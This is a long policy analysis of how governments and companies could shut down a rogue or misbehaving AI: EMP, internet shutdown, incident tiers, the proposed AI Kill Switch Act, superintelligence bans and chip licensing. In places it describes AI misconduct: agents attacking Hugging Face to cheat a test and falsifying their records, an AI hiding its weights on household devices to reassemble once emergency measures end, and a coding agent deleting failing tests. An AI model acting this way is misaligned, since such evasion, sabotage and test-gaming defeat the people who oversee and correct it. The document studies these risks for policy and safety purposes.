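Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have also been practising for how the public and Washington would react to a disaster, most likely a cyberattack on services such as banking or the internet, according to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026). Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, objects that cybersecurity policy has followed the same script for thirty years, in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and only the aftermath of a catastrophe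 or fear of one can move politicians to act. Journalists then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat.

Lawson is right that a rehearsal is not evidence that an attack is coming, however important the participants. RAND's players fit part of his description, since in two runs they worried about a public panic, while this year's polls show little sign of one. But the lack of a plan is still a gap even if a crisis is unlikely. How much to spend on filling it depends on the probability of a crisis, which has to be estimated from other evidence.

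### Electromagnetic pulse

RAND's players suggested electromagnetic pulse weapons without knowing whether they would work. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined these weapons, a global internet shutdown and software that fights the rogue AI. He chose these options because each could in principle reach the whole world and the United States might be able to use it alone and quickly. He considered only an AI that threatens human well-being on a huge scale or the survival of the government, since nothing less could justify the damage these options would cause.

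A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces a pulse that induces sudden voltages in wires and circuits. The field on the ground can reach about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna and destroy small components attached to it. More powerful weapons don't raise that peak by much. The pulse can affect over a million square kilometres, but in most of that area the field is less than half its peak strength. It exceeds three-quarters of the peak only over about 100,000 square kilometres. The number of weapons needed is therefore roughly:

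detonations = area to cover ÷ 100,000 km²

The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometres, so at one explosion per 100,000 square kilometres, covering it would take about 80 explosions. Vermeer's own estimate is 50 to 100. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, and nobody knows how long that takes.

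Even then the AI might survive. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field about tenfold, and Vermeer suspects that large computing centres are among the better-shielded buildings. The pulse could therefore wreck the electricity grid but leave many of the AI's chips intact. Losing the grid would also hurt the AI, but people might suffer more, and they would need power and communications to deal with whatever was left. If the authorities know which data centres the AI is using, they can cut the power to those buildings instead.

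The most serious objection to using an electromagnetic pulse is probably the risk of nuclear war. If the United States set one off over other countries, it would look like the start of a nuclear attack, and their governments might retaliate before anyone could explain. Persuading them beforehand would take the kind of coordination that this option is supposed to make unnecessary. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be viable.

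### Shutting down the internet

The aim of cutting off the internet would be to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and coordinating its existing copies. But many companies in many countries control the routes that data takes, and most of the largest are probably outside the United States. To halt traffic worldwide, a government would need nearly all of these companies to act together.

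The directory that translates website names into numerical addresses looks easier to shut down, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its top level have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would still work for about a day, since other computers keep copies of the directory. An AI might not need it anyway, as software can use the numerical addresses directly, and the loss would disrupt people much more than the AI.

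Physically disconnecting every network fast enough to help is hopeless, because there are over 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned, as well as satellites and private links. Disabling the busiest sites would slow traffic a great deal, which might be worthwhile against agents that need to exchange large files, but it would not delete copies already running. People would have to hunt down those copies without the internet, while hospitals, banks and traffic systems struggled to function.

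### Software that hunts other software

Vermeer considers two kinds of counter-AI software. The first, which he calls digital vermin, would spread through computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. It would have to adapt fast enough to compete with an intelligent opponent. Ideally, its makers would include a kill switch so they could remove it afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

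The second kind, hunter/killer AI, would seek out the rogue AI and delete it. To succeed, it might need as much freedom to act as its target has, and its makers could then lose control of it too. Restrictions that kept it safe might also make it too weak to do the job. It could have an advantage in computing power, because its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal capacity from scattered machines. Vermeer thinks software is more likely to work than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, but neither kind of software exists.

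He concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't stop a rogue AI that had already spread worldwide, that governments should coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention is vital. Because he was looking for something America could do alone, immediately and everywhere, he left out cutting power to particular data centres and dividing networks into isolated parts. He found no global off switch, but his study doesn't rule out that more limited measures would help.

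He also assumed a very capable opponent, one that could perhaps find new routes through a broken network. A less capable system might depend on the same services people use. Vermeer and Heitzenrater point out in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligence would have limits, since it would still have to obey the laws of computation and physics.

### Smaller shutdowns prepared in advance

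Researchers who favour halting AI development reached a similar view of what a shutdown can do. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, mostly discuss negotiated halts, but an appendix covers emergencies. They consider it fairly straightforward to shut down an AI that is confined to data centres. If it has spread widely to personal computers, they don't know whether a shutdown is technically possible. They suggest research into electromagnetic pulses, powerful cyberweapons and cutting off parts of the electricity grid. Vermeer's paper, published some months later, gives good reasons to doubt that the pulses would work.

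Most of their other suggestions would take effect earlier. Cloud providers, financial services and online job platforms could check that their customers are real people, which would make it harder for an AI to rent computers or earn money. Publicity campaigns could urge people not to help it. These measures are much cheaper than attacking the grid, and some would also hinder ordinary fraud. But they can't stop a person from knowingly renting a server on an AI's behalf.

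Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that developers and governments had not agreed on clear thresholds for when an incident requires an emergency response. A year later, officials in the European exercises still had no agreed threshold. Somani and colleagues also warned that containment may fail if an AI has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices, and they recommended shared definitions, regular drills and mandatory incident reporting.

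Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes two kinds of response. If an AI is deliberately working against people, leaders should authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they confirm the threat is gone. If systems get out of control by accident, for example because many agents are reacting to one another too quickly, automatic circuit breakers should separate them, similar to how stock exchanges halt trading in a crash.

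| Severity | Response to a hostile AI | Response to an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: at most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, countermeasure AI | Automatic kill switches, human approval for key steps |
| Class 1: restrictions on infrastructure | Cutting networks, denying computing power, international action | Emergency shutdown orders, dividing up national networks |
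| Class 2: emergency shutdown of infrastructure | Switching off power and production | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries |

Automatic measures make sense because events can move faster than a committee can decide. Sources quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) said OpenAI's models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks. But Gruetzemacher generally advises against automatic triggers for Class 2, where a false alarm could cut off medicine, food and water for billions of people.

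His scheme requires officials to know whether an AI is hostile, which RAND's players had no way to find out. The July incident doesn't fit neatly into either column, since the agents attacked on purpose but mainly to cheat on a test. Officials facing a similar incident would probably have to start with measures that appear in both columns, such as isolating the machines, and work out the cause later.

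A contained hostile AI could also spread again if copies of it survive when the authorities restore the network. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that hides pieces of its weights on many household devices, along with a program that monitors the news and reassembles the model once the emergency measures end. He concedes that the reassembled model would run very slowly. Replacing the affected computers and network equipment would make it nearly certain that no copies survived, but he doesn't expect anyone to do that unless the damage had come close to ending humanity.

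### Whether anyone would press the button

All these plans assume that somebody orders the shutdown. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, then took him back under pressure. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, a Second Thoughts essay written soon afterwards, treats the dismissal as an emergency button that worked until people forced the board to undo it. Employees stood to lose large payouts from a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. The essay argues that shutting down an AI that much of the economy relied on would cause a far greater outcry.

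The people who would lose from a shutdown know who they are, while everyone shares the benefit, which is a smaller chance of an uncertain disaster. The evidence is likely to be new and confusing, so leaders can always find a reason to wait for more analysis. NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 despite warnings about the cold, and the mayor of New Orleans did not order an evacuation until the day before Hurricane Katrina arrived. A leader who acts in time may get no credit, since nobody sees the disaster that was avoided.

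One reader of the essay objected that the board failed because it never gave a convincing reason, and that people would accept a shutdown if they were given a good reason. That is a fair criticism of the comparison, but it doesn't help much in an emergency, when the evidence may become convincing only after the AI has spread.

In most of the essay's examples people hesitate, but governments sometimes act quickly, as Germany did after Fukushima and U.S. officials did with Fable 5. Those officials didn't own the model, while Anthropic stood to lose money and refused to withdraw it voluntarily. OpenAI's own staff also advised against stopping the evaluation that later led to the Hugging Face attack. People seem to hesitate most when they have something to lose by stopping.

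This supports the essay's main proposal that an independent body with clear criteria should make the decision. The proposal is modelled on the range safety officer at a rocket launch, who can destroy a failing rocket without asking the people who built it. But the June order shows that outsiders can also act too hastily. The author also wants companies to rehearse shutdowns, because they may not know where every copy is running, as OpenAI discovered in July.

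Dependence matters even to a perfectly impartial official. Suppose p is the probability that the AI is really dangerous, H the harm a shutdown would prevent and C the harm the shutdown would cause. Ordering it is worthwhile if:

p > C ÷ H

An official should be more than 50% sure before ordering a shutdown that would do half as much harm as it prevents, but a 10% suspicion is enough if it would do a tenth as much. Switching off a country's power could be so destructive that only near-certainty would justify it, and Gruetzemacher doubts that officials could be that sure quickly.

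He therefore recommends preparing food supplies, medicines and the electricity grid for a shutdown, so that leaders know the harm would be manageable and are more willing to order one. These preparations would also make mistaken shutdowns more likely but less damaging.

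## What proposed laws and treaties could switch off

An official who decides that a shutdown is justified needs the legal power to order one. No American statute written for AI grants that power, so the Commerce Department used export law in June 2026. Lawmakers and campaigners have proposed several ways to provide it. The most important difference between these proposals is who would receive the order, because an order can only stop machines that its recipient controls.

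### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, is the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation, according to Perez. Companies would have to keep the ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". The U.S. House of Representatives draft lists four kinds:

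- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, which kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

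The second trigger requires a disaster, but trivial behavior could meet the fourth. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the code is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. A Secretary who wanted to intervene could probably find a reason most weeks, and the main limit would be the requirement that the response be proportionate.

The power is also narrow in that it applies only after an incident has happened. A company's warning that its model was about to cause a disaster would not be enough. The draft asks the Secretary to consider requiring companies to have graduated measures ready for a "credible risk", but such a risk would not trigger the emergency power.

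The sponsors promised in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that their bill would address the problems behind both the June order and the July attack, but it fits neither case well. In June, Amazon's researchers used prompts to get past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had not pursued a goal of its own, and nobody had died, so none of the bill's four triggers clearly applies. The July attack grew out of a test, and the draft excludes incidents in structured testing. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that by August 6, models from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests. Lieu cited hacks like these as a reason to pass the bill quickly, but a company could argue that the exclusion covers all of them.

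### Which companies and models the bill covers

A system falls under the bill only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Suppose an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2.50 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed, which gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The threshold is then:

$100,000,000 ÷ $2.50 × 1.4 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations

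That is about six times Epoch AI's estimate for the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. If cloud prices halved, a developer could use twice as much computing and still stay below the threshold. The bill would therefore cover fewer models as computing got cheaper, unless the Secretary adjusted for this in the yearly revision of the definitions.

The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this excludes every new model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it had earned nothing from it in 2025. A court might treat successive models as one technology, but the drafters could have avoided the question by counting a company's total AI revenue. The bill also excludes any model that a developer keeps for its own staff, however capable. Broadband Breakfast points out that the research model behind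 most of July's attack was one of these. Organisations that run or offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt too.

A company that received an order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Perez notes that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for returning a system to service, so a company would have little basis for contesting how long its shutdown lasts.

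Violators could be fined up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions. Defying an emergency order for a year would cost up to $7.3 billion. If a company earned more than that from a model, paying the fine would be cheaper than switching the model off. But the Attorney General could also sue, and few large companies would openly defy a federal court.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. PolicyRisk lists at least eleven cosponsors as of early October, two of them Republicans. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends in early January, Lieu will have to introduce it again.

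### Bills that act before release

Lieu acknowledged in August that his bill, as written, would not affect open-weight models. He called them a difficult problem, because people can change a model however they like once its developer has put it online. But the draft tells the Secretary, when revising the definitions, to consider how developers release their weights, so a later rule might reach some companies that host open-weight models, though it could not reach everyone with a copy.

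The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would intervene earlier. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join a Department of Energy evaluation programme. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* explains that releasing an open-source system counts as deploying it, so the rule would apply before publication, while the developer can still keep the weights private. The text on congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for deploying a system without complying. But Moonshot AI could publish a model from China, and Americans could download it.

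Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new and expanded AI data centres in March 2026. Their bill would also ban exporting AI hardware to countries without comparable rules, according to LegisLetter's *S. 4214*. The moratorium would slow the growth of computing power but leave every existing data centre running. Neither bill has become law.

California came closer to a shutdown law in 2024, when its legislature passed S.B. 1047, but the governor vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers to be able to halt a model's training, the model itself and every modified version they controlled. In some circumstances, it would also have required operators of large computing clusters to have a shutdown capability.

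### Britain's data-centre proposal

A British proposal would let the government shut down data centres in an emergency. The order would go to their operators, so it could stop a hosted model, a stolen copy or an open-weight model on rented servers. The government would not have to prove which model was running or how much it earned.

The order would also stop other customers' systems in the building, so ministers would be reluctant to use the power unless they knew exactly which site to cut off. A shutdown in Britain would not affect a model on American servers, and a developer might move its British traffic abroad. The power, which is still a proposal, would be most useful against an agent that had taken over machines in a known British building.

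### The bills to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill's definition covers any AI that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, as well as any AI that could work out how to destroy humanity or strip it of power and then do so.

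*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, sets a lower bar. A system qualifies if it matches human performance across a broad range of domains, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. This lower bar could extend the ban to existing systems. METR has found that public models already match or beat skilled people on most of its coding and optimisation tasks, and a prosecutor could argue that today's best models match people broadly enough to count.

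The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans and modify their own functions. Some of the agents in the July attack falsified their own records, so a strict regulator might conclude that existing models already have a banned characteristic, although Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

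A separate pause would apply to work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Developers would have a clearer path to resuming work than German utilities had in 2011, but the government would control when the pause ended. Depending on their view of AI, a president could prolong it by leaving posts empty or end it quickly with weak rules.

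The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

The British proposal to ban superintelligence has not become law either. A British ban could bind Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but not developers elsewhere. If only Britain acted, DeepMind's owner could move the work to another country.

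### Stop rules already in force

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven.

| Law | What it can stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems in use, and the supply of general-purpose models | The organisation using the system, or public authorities for supply |
| South Korea's informatization law | A running AI system or service, to prevent imminent harm to people | The head of any central government agency |
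| South Korea's AI law | A service that breaches safety duties | The science minister, after an investigation |
| Vietnam's AI law | A system, after a serious incident | Its developer or provider, or a state agency |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Illegal content, or a service whose provider refuses to correct it | The provider or regulators |
| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI | A service with a major security threat | The provider, or regulators if it refuses to correct violations |
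| California's AI Transparency Act | A customer's use of a system that can no longer label its output as AI-made | The provider, with public lawyers able to sue |

Only the EU's law, the first Korean law and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a system itself, and Vietnam's divides responsibility most clearly. In Korea, any of dozens of officials could demand an emergency shutdown, but no office is responsible for carrying one out.

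The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring, to have a "stop" button or something similar that halts them in a safe state. The developer builds the button, and the organisation using the system assigns someone to press it. No public authority may press it. If a hospital halted a faulty diagnostic system, the same system would keep running in other hospitals until they stopped it too or a regulator had it recalled.

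The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such an order would probably get a hosted model out of Europe. The provider of an open-weight model could take down its own download page but do little more. The Act is law, but its duties take effect in stages.

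Its reporting deadlines suit a slow-moving harm better than a cyberattack. Companies must report most serious incidents involving high-risk systems within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. The July attack on Hugging Face lasted about two days.

The count of seven understates what governments can do because it leaves out laws that were not written for AI. Italy blocked ChatGPT under privacy law, and the United States got Fable 5 withdrawn under export law. But the governments had to interpret those laws broadly to cover the problem, and the companies had little idea in advance when a regulator might use them.

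Perez argues more convincingly that the laws assume a single place to stop a system. He identifies six places where somebody can halt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to outside tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. None of the laws he examined covers the servers that a deployment runs on, the chips or the power supply, and none provides for a halt at several places at once.

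That lack of coordination has hampered responses to other software. When the Conficker worm spread in 2008, antivirus companies and internet registries formed a voluntary group to contain it. One participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez would let an agency order hosts and computing providers to interrupt a specific activity. Each order would give reasons, expire unless renewed, and state what must happen before the system could return.

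### The case for prohibition

Andrea Miotti leads ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". ControlAI also supports the AI Kill Switch Act. Its American director, Connor Leahy, called the bill a great step but said that extinction risk needs more work.

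The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives a fuller argument for why a kill switch is not enough. Developers train AI systems rather than designing their goals directly, so they cannot be sure what a system will pursue once it is far more capable than they are. Such a system could achieve most goals better if nobody could turn it off, so it would have a reason to behave well until it could prevent a shutdown. People might get no second attempt if their first failed. If this is right, a government has to prevent the system from being built.

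Some people in the industry agree with at least part of this. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told supporters of the Sanders bill that the most likely result of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was less certain and said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong.

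The weakest step in MIRI's argument is probably the claim that there would be no useful warning. The agents in July misbehaved openly enough for Hugging Face to catch them, and OpenAI shut the models down. A defender of MIRI's view would answer that those agents were far from superintelligent and that OpenAI still ignored several warnings. The July incident therefore supports working on better shutdowns for present systems, but it provides little evidence about whether a shutdown would work on a system that could outwit its operators.

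### Tracking chips and making them ask permission

A ban needs a way to catch violators, and most proposals rely on tracking the specialised chips that large models require. Few companies can make these chips, so governments could start counting them at a small number of places.

One way to track a chip after its sale is to have a trusted server send it a coded message that only that chip can answer. No signal travels faster than light, so the time until the reply arrives limits how far away the chip can be:

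distance ≤ speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

If a server in Frankfurt gets an answer from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and cannot be in China. A slow network can make a chip look farther away, but never closer. An owner could cheat by extracting the chip's secret code and letting another machine answer. Tracking only locates chips, so somebody would still have to switch them off.

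Chips that need a licence could switch themselves off. Each would contain a security module holding a licence with an expiry date, and would stop working after that date unless the manufacturer or a regulator sent a new licence. The new licence would be signed so that the chip could recognise it as genuine. Perez observes that this reverses the usual default, since a machine would stop unless somebody decided to let it continue.

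The length of the licence determines how soon chips stop running after renewals end. If licences last 30 days and renewal dates are spread evenly, chips would run for another 15 days on average, and the last would stop after 30. One-day licences would shut chips down much faster, but a fault at the licensing office could then cut off hospitals and banks within a day, and the office would become an attractive target for hackers.

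In a 2025 paper on technical requirements, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of MIRI describe the measures a halt would need and how ready those measures are. The table groups the main kinds of measure by the obstacles that remain.

| Measure | What it would help to stop | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recording chip sales and inspecting known data centres | Secret large training runs | Mostly laws, staff and access |
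| Gathering chips into registered sites | Training and large-scale inference elsewhere | Agreement between countries, and the power to move chips |
| Monitoring chip factories | New chips outside the system | Cooperation from a few manufacturing countries |
| Location checks and licences built into chips | Use of smuggled or forbidden chips | Secure designs, and replacement of older chips |
| Protecting weights and limiting their publication | Copies outside anyone's control | Better security, and action before release |

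The measures closest to ready deal with large sites. Barnett and colleagues accept that if strong models have already spread, governments might also have to control consumer computers, which would be a far larger undertaking than anything else in the table.

MIRI also published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the Sanders bill's threshold, and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Countries would register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. People could keep using many existing AI applications.

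That limit is low for a treaty, but it would still allow someone to run a private copy of a capable model. A compressed Kimi K3 needs two eight-chip servers to hold it, which would be almost exactly at the limit because their H200 chips are about as fast as H100s.

### The objections

Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." If he is right, an American ban would let China win. According to Casar, some people in the tech industry also oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Casar replied that no other industry sets its own safety limits based on how much risk it is willing to take. That is a fair argument for regulation, but it does not address the worry about China.

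MIRI replies, more convincingly, that a country wins nothing by building a superintelligence first if nobody can control it. But both governments would have to believe this, and each would need a way to check that the other had stopped. Inspectors could probably find a frontier-scale data centre from its buildings and electricity use. A cluster of a few dozen chips would be much easier to hide, though it would take far longer to train anything dangerous.

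Checking compliance by tracking where every advanced chip is, and perhaps what it is doing, could expose companies' secrets and political opponents' activities. Supporters of a ban can limit the intrusion by covering only data-centre chips, but that limit gets harder to defend as smaller machines become able to run stronger models. The longer a ban is delayed, the more intrusive it becomes. Supporters see this as a reason to act early, but anyone who doubts that a ban will ever be needed could see it as a warning that the policy leads to wider surveillance.

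A licensing body would also hold enormous power, since it could switch off a rival country's computing or a critic's business. Allied governments experienced this on a small scale under the June order. One technical safeguard is to require several governments to sign each licence, so that none could misuse this power alone. This would also let any one of them block renewals, unless the rules allowed a majority to act.

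The benefits lost to a ban depend on what it forbids and how long it lasts. A treaty that leaves current applications running would forgo future medicines and scientific discoveries, while a halt to existing models would also disrupt work that people already rely on. By contrast, Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, compares control systems to the brakes that let cars go fast. That is a good argument for the AI Kill Switch Act, which would allow development to continue. It is a weaker argument for a permanent ban, because drivers can release their brakes, while a permanent ban is meant to stay in place.

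No definition of superintelligence is likely to work for long. If a law covers only systems that beat people in most domains, a developer could divide the abilities among several models and connect them with ordinary software. A limit on training operations is easier to measure, but developers can get more ability from the same computing each year, and distillation can transfer skills into a model far below the limit. Supporters could reply that governments still collect taxes despite the same problem in tax law. The comparison works for large companies, which auditors can visit repeatedly, but a single missed case could defeat a ban meant to prevent even one superintelligence.

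### Proposals to slow down together

Industry leaders have mostly proposed agreements about the speed of AI development. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. Amodei said something similar in February, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Ordinary employees signed the July call for an international capacity to pace AI development, and so did Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

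OpenAI made a more specific offer on November 30, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, which also wants a limit, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

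Pacing would also leave existing systems running. Perez found that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's safety policy provides for stopping a model that is already running. In its policy, OpenAI commits to halting development at a critical level of risk. In August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached that level in hacking. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but continued developing it.

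The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, is also voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It recommends four layers of controls and audits but does not mention halting a system.

The United States and China have begun to discuss shared rules for AI. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards. The two countries set up a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

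The channel could be useful in a crisis like the one in RAND's exercise, whose players wanted this kind of contact with China. But neither government has agreed to accept inspections or stop anything, and Trump told the UN in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

### What each proposal would reach

A copy of a model that has left its developer's control is the hardest case for most of these measures. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a model that gained unauthorised access to its own weights would trigger the emergency power. The Secretary could order the developer to shut down its machines, but a stolen copy would keep running on someone else's. Chip licences could stop that copy even if no one knew who had it, provided the thief used chips with working locks.

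The table assumes that each proposal takes effect as drafted.

| Instrument | Hosted frontier model | Stolen weights | Open-weight model on rented servers | Small model on a home computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, after a covered incident, if the model meets the cost and revenue tests | No, because the order binds the developer and not the thief | Rarely, because the host would have to earn $500 million from the model | No, because personal use is exempt |
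| British data-centre power | Only the machines in Britain | Yes, if officials can trace the copy to a British data centre | Yes in Britain, along with other customers' systems | No, because it is not in a data centre |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Only if it meets a banned definition; the pause applies to new development | Illegal if it meets a banned definition, but police must find it | The same, and American hosts are easier to find than thieves | Unlikely to meet the definition, and hard to find if it did |
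| EU AI Act | Yes, because the Commission can order it off the European market | No, because a recall order goes to the provider | Partly, because the provider can withdraw its own download but not other people's copies | No, because private use carries no duty to stop |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Before release, if the developer has not complied | No, because a thief would ignore the evaluation | Before publication only, and not if the developer is beyond American reach | No, because most small models are below the threshold |
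| Chip licences | Yes, once the data centre's chips have locks | Yes, on chips with locks | Yes, on chips with locks, though other work on them stops too | No, unless gaming cards have locks as well |
| MIRI's draft treaty | It could keep running under monitoring | Only if inspectors find the cluster, which may be below the limit | Yes at large hosts, which must register | No, because one card is far below the limit |
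| Company pacing agreements | No, because they slow new development | No, because a thief has not signed | No, unless its developer joins before release | No, because the copy is already out |
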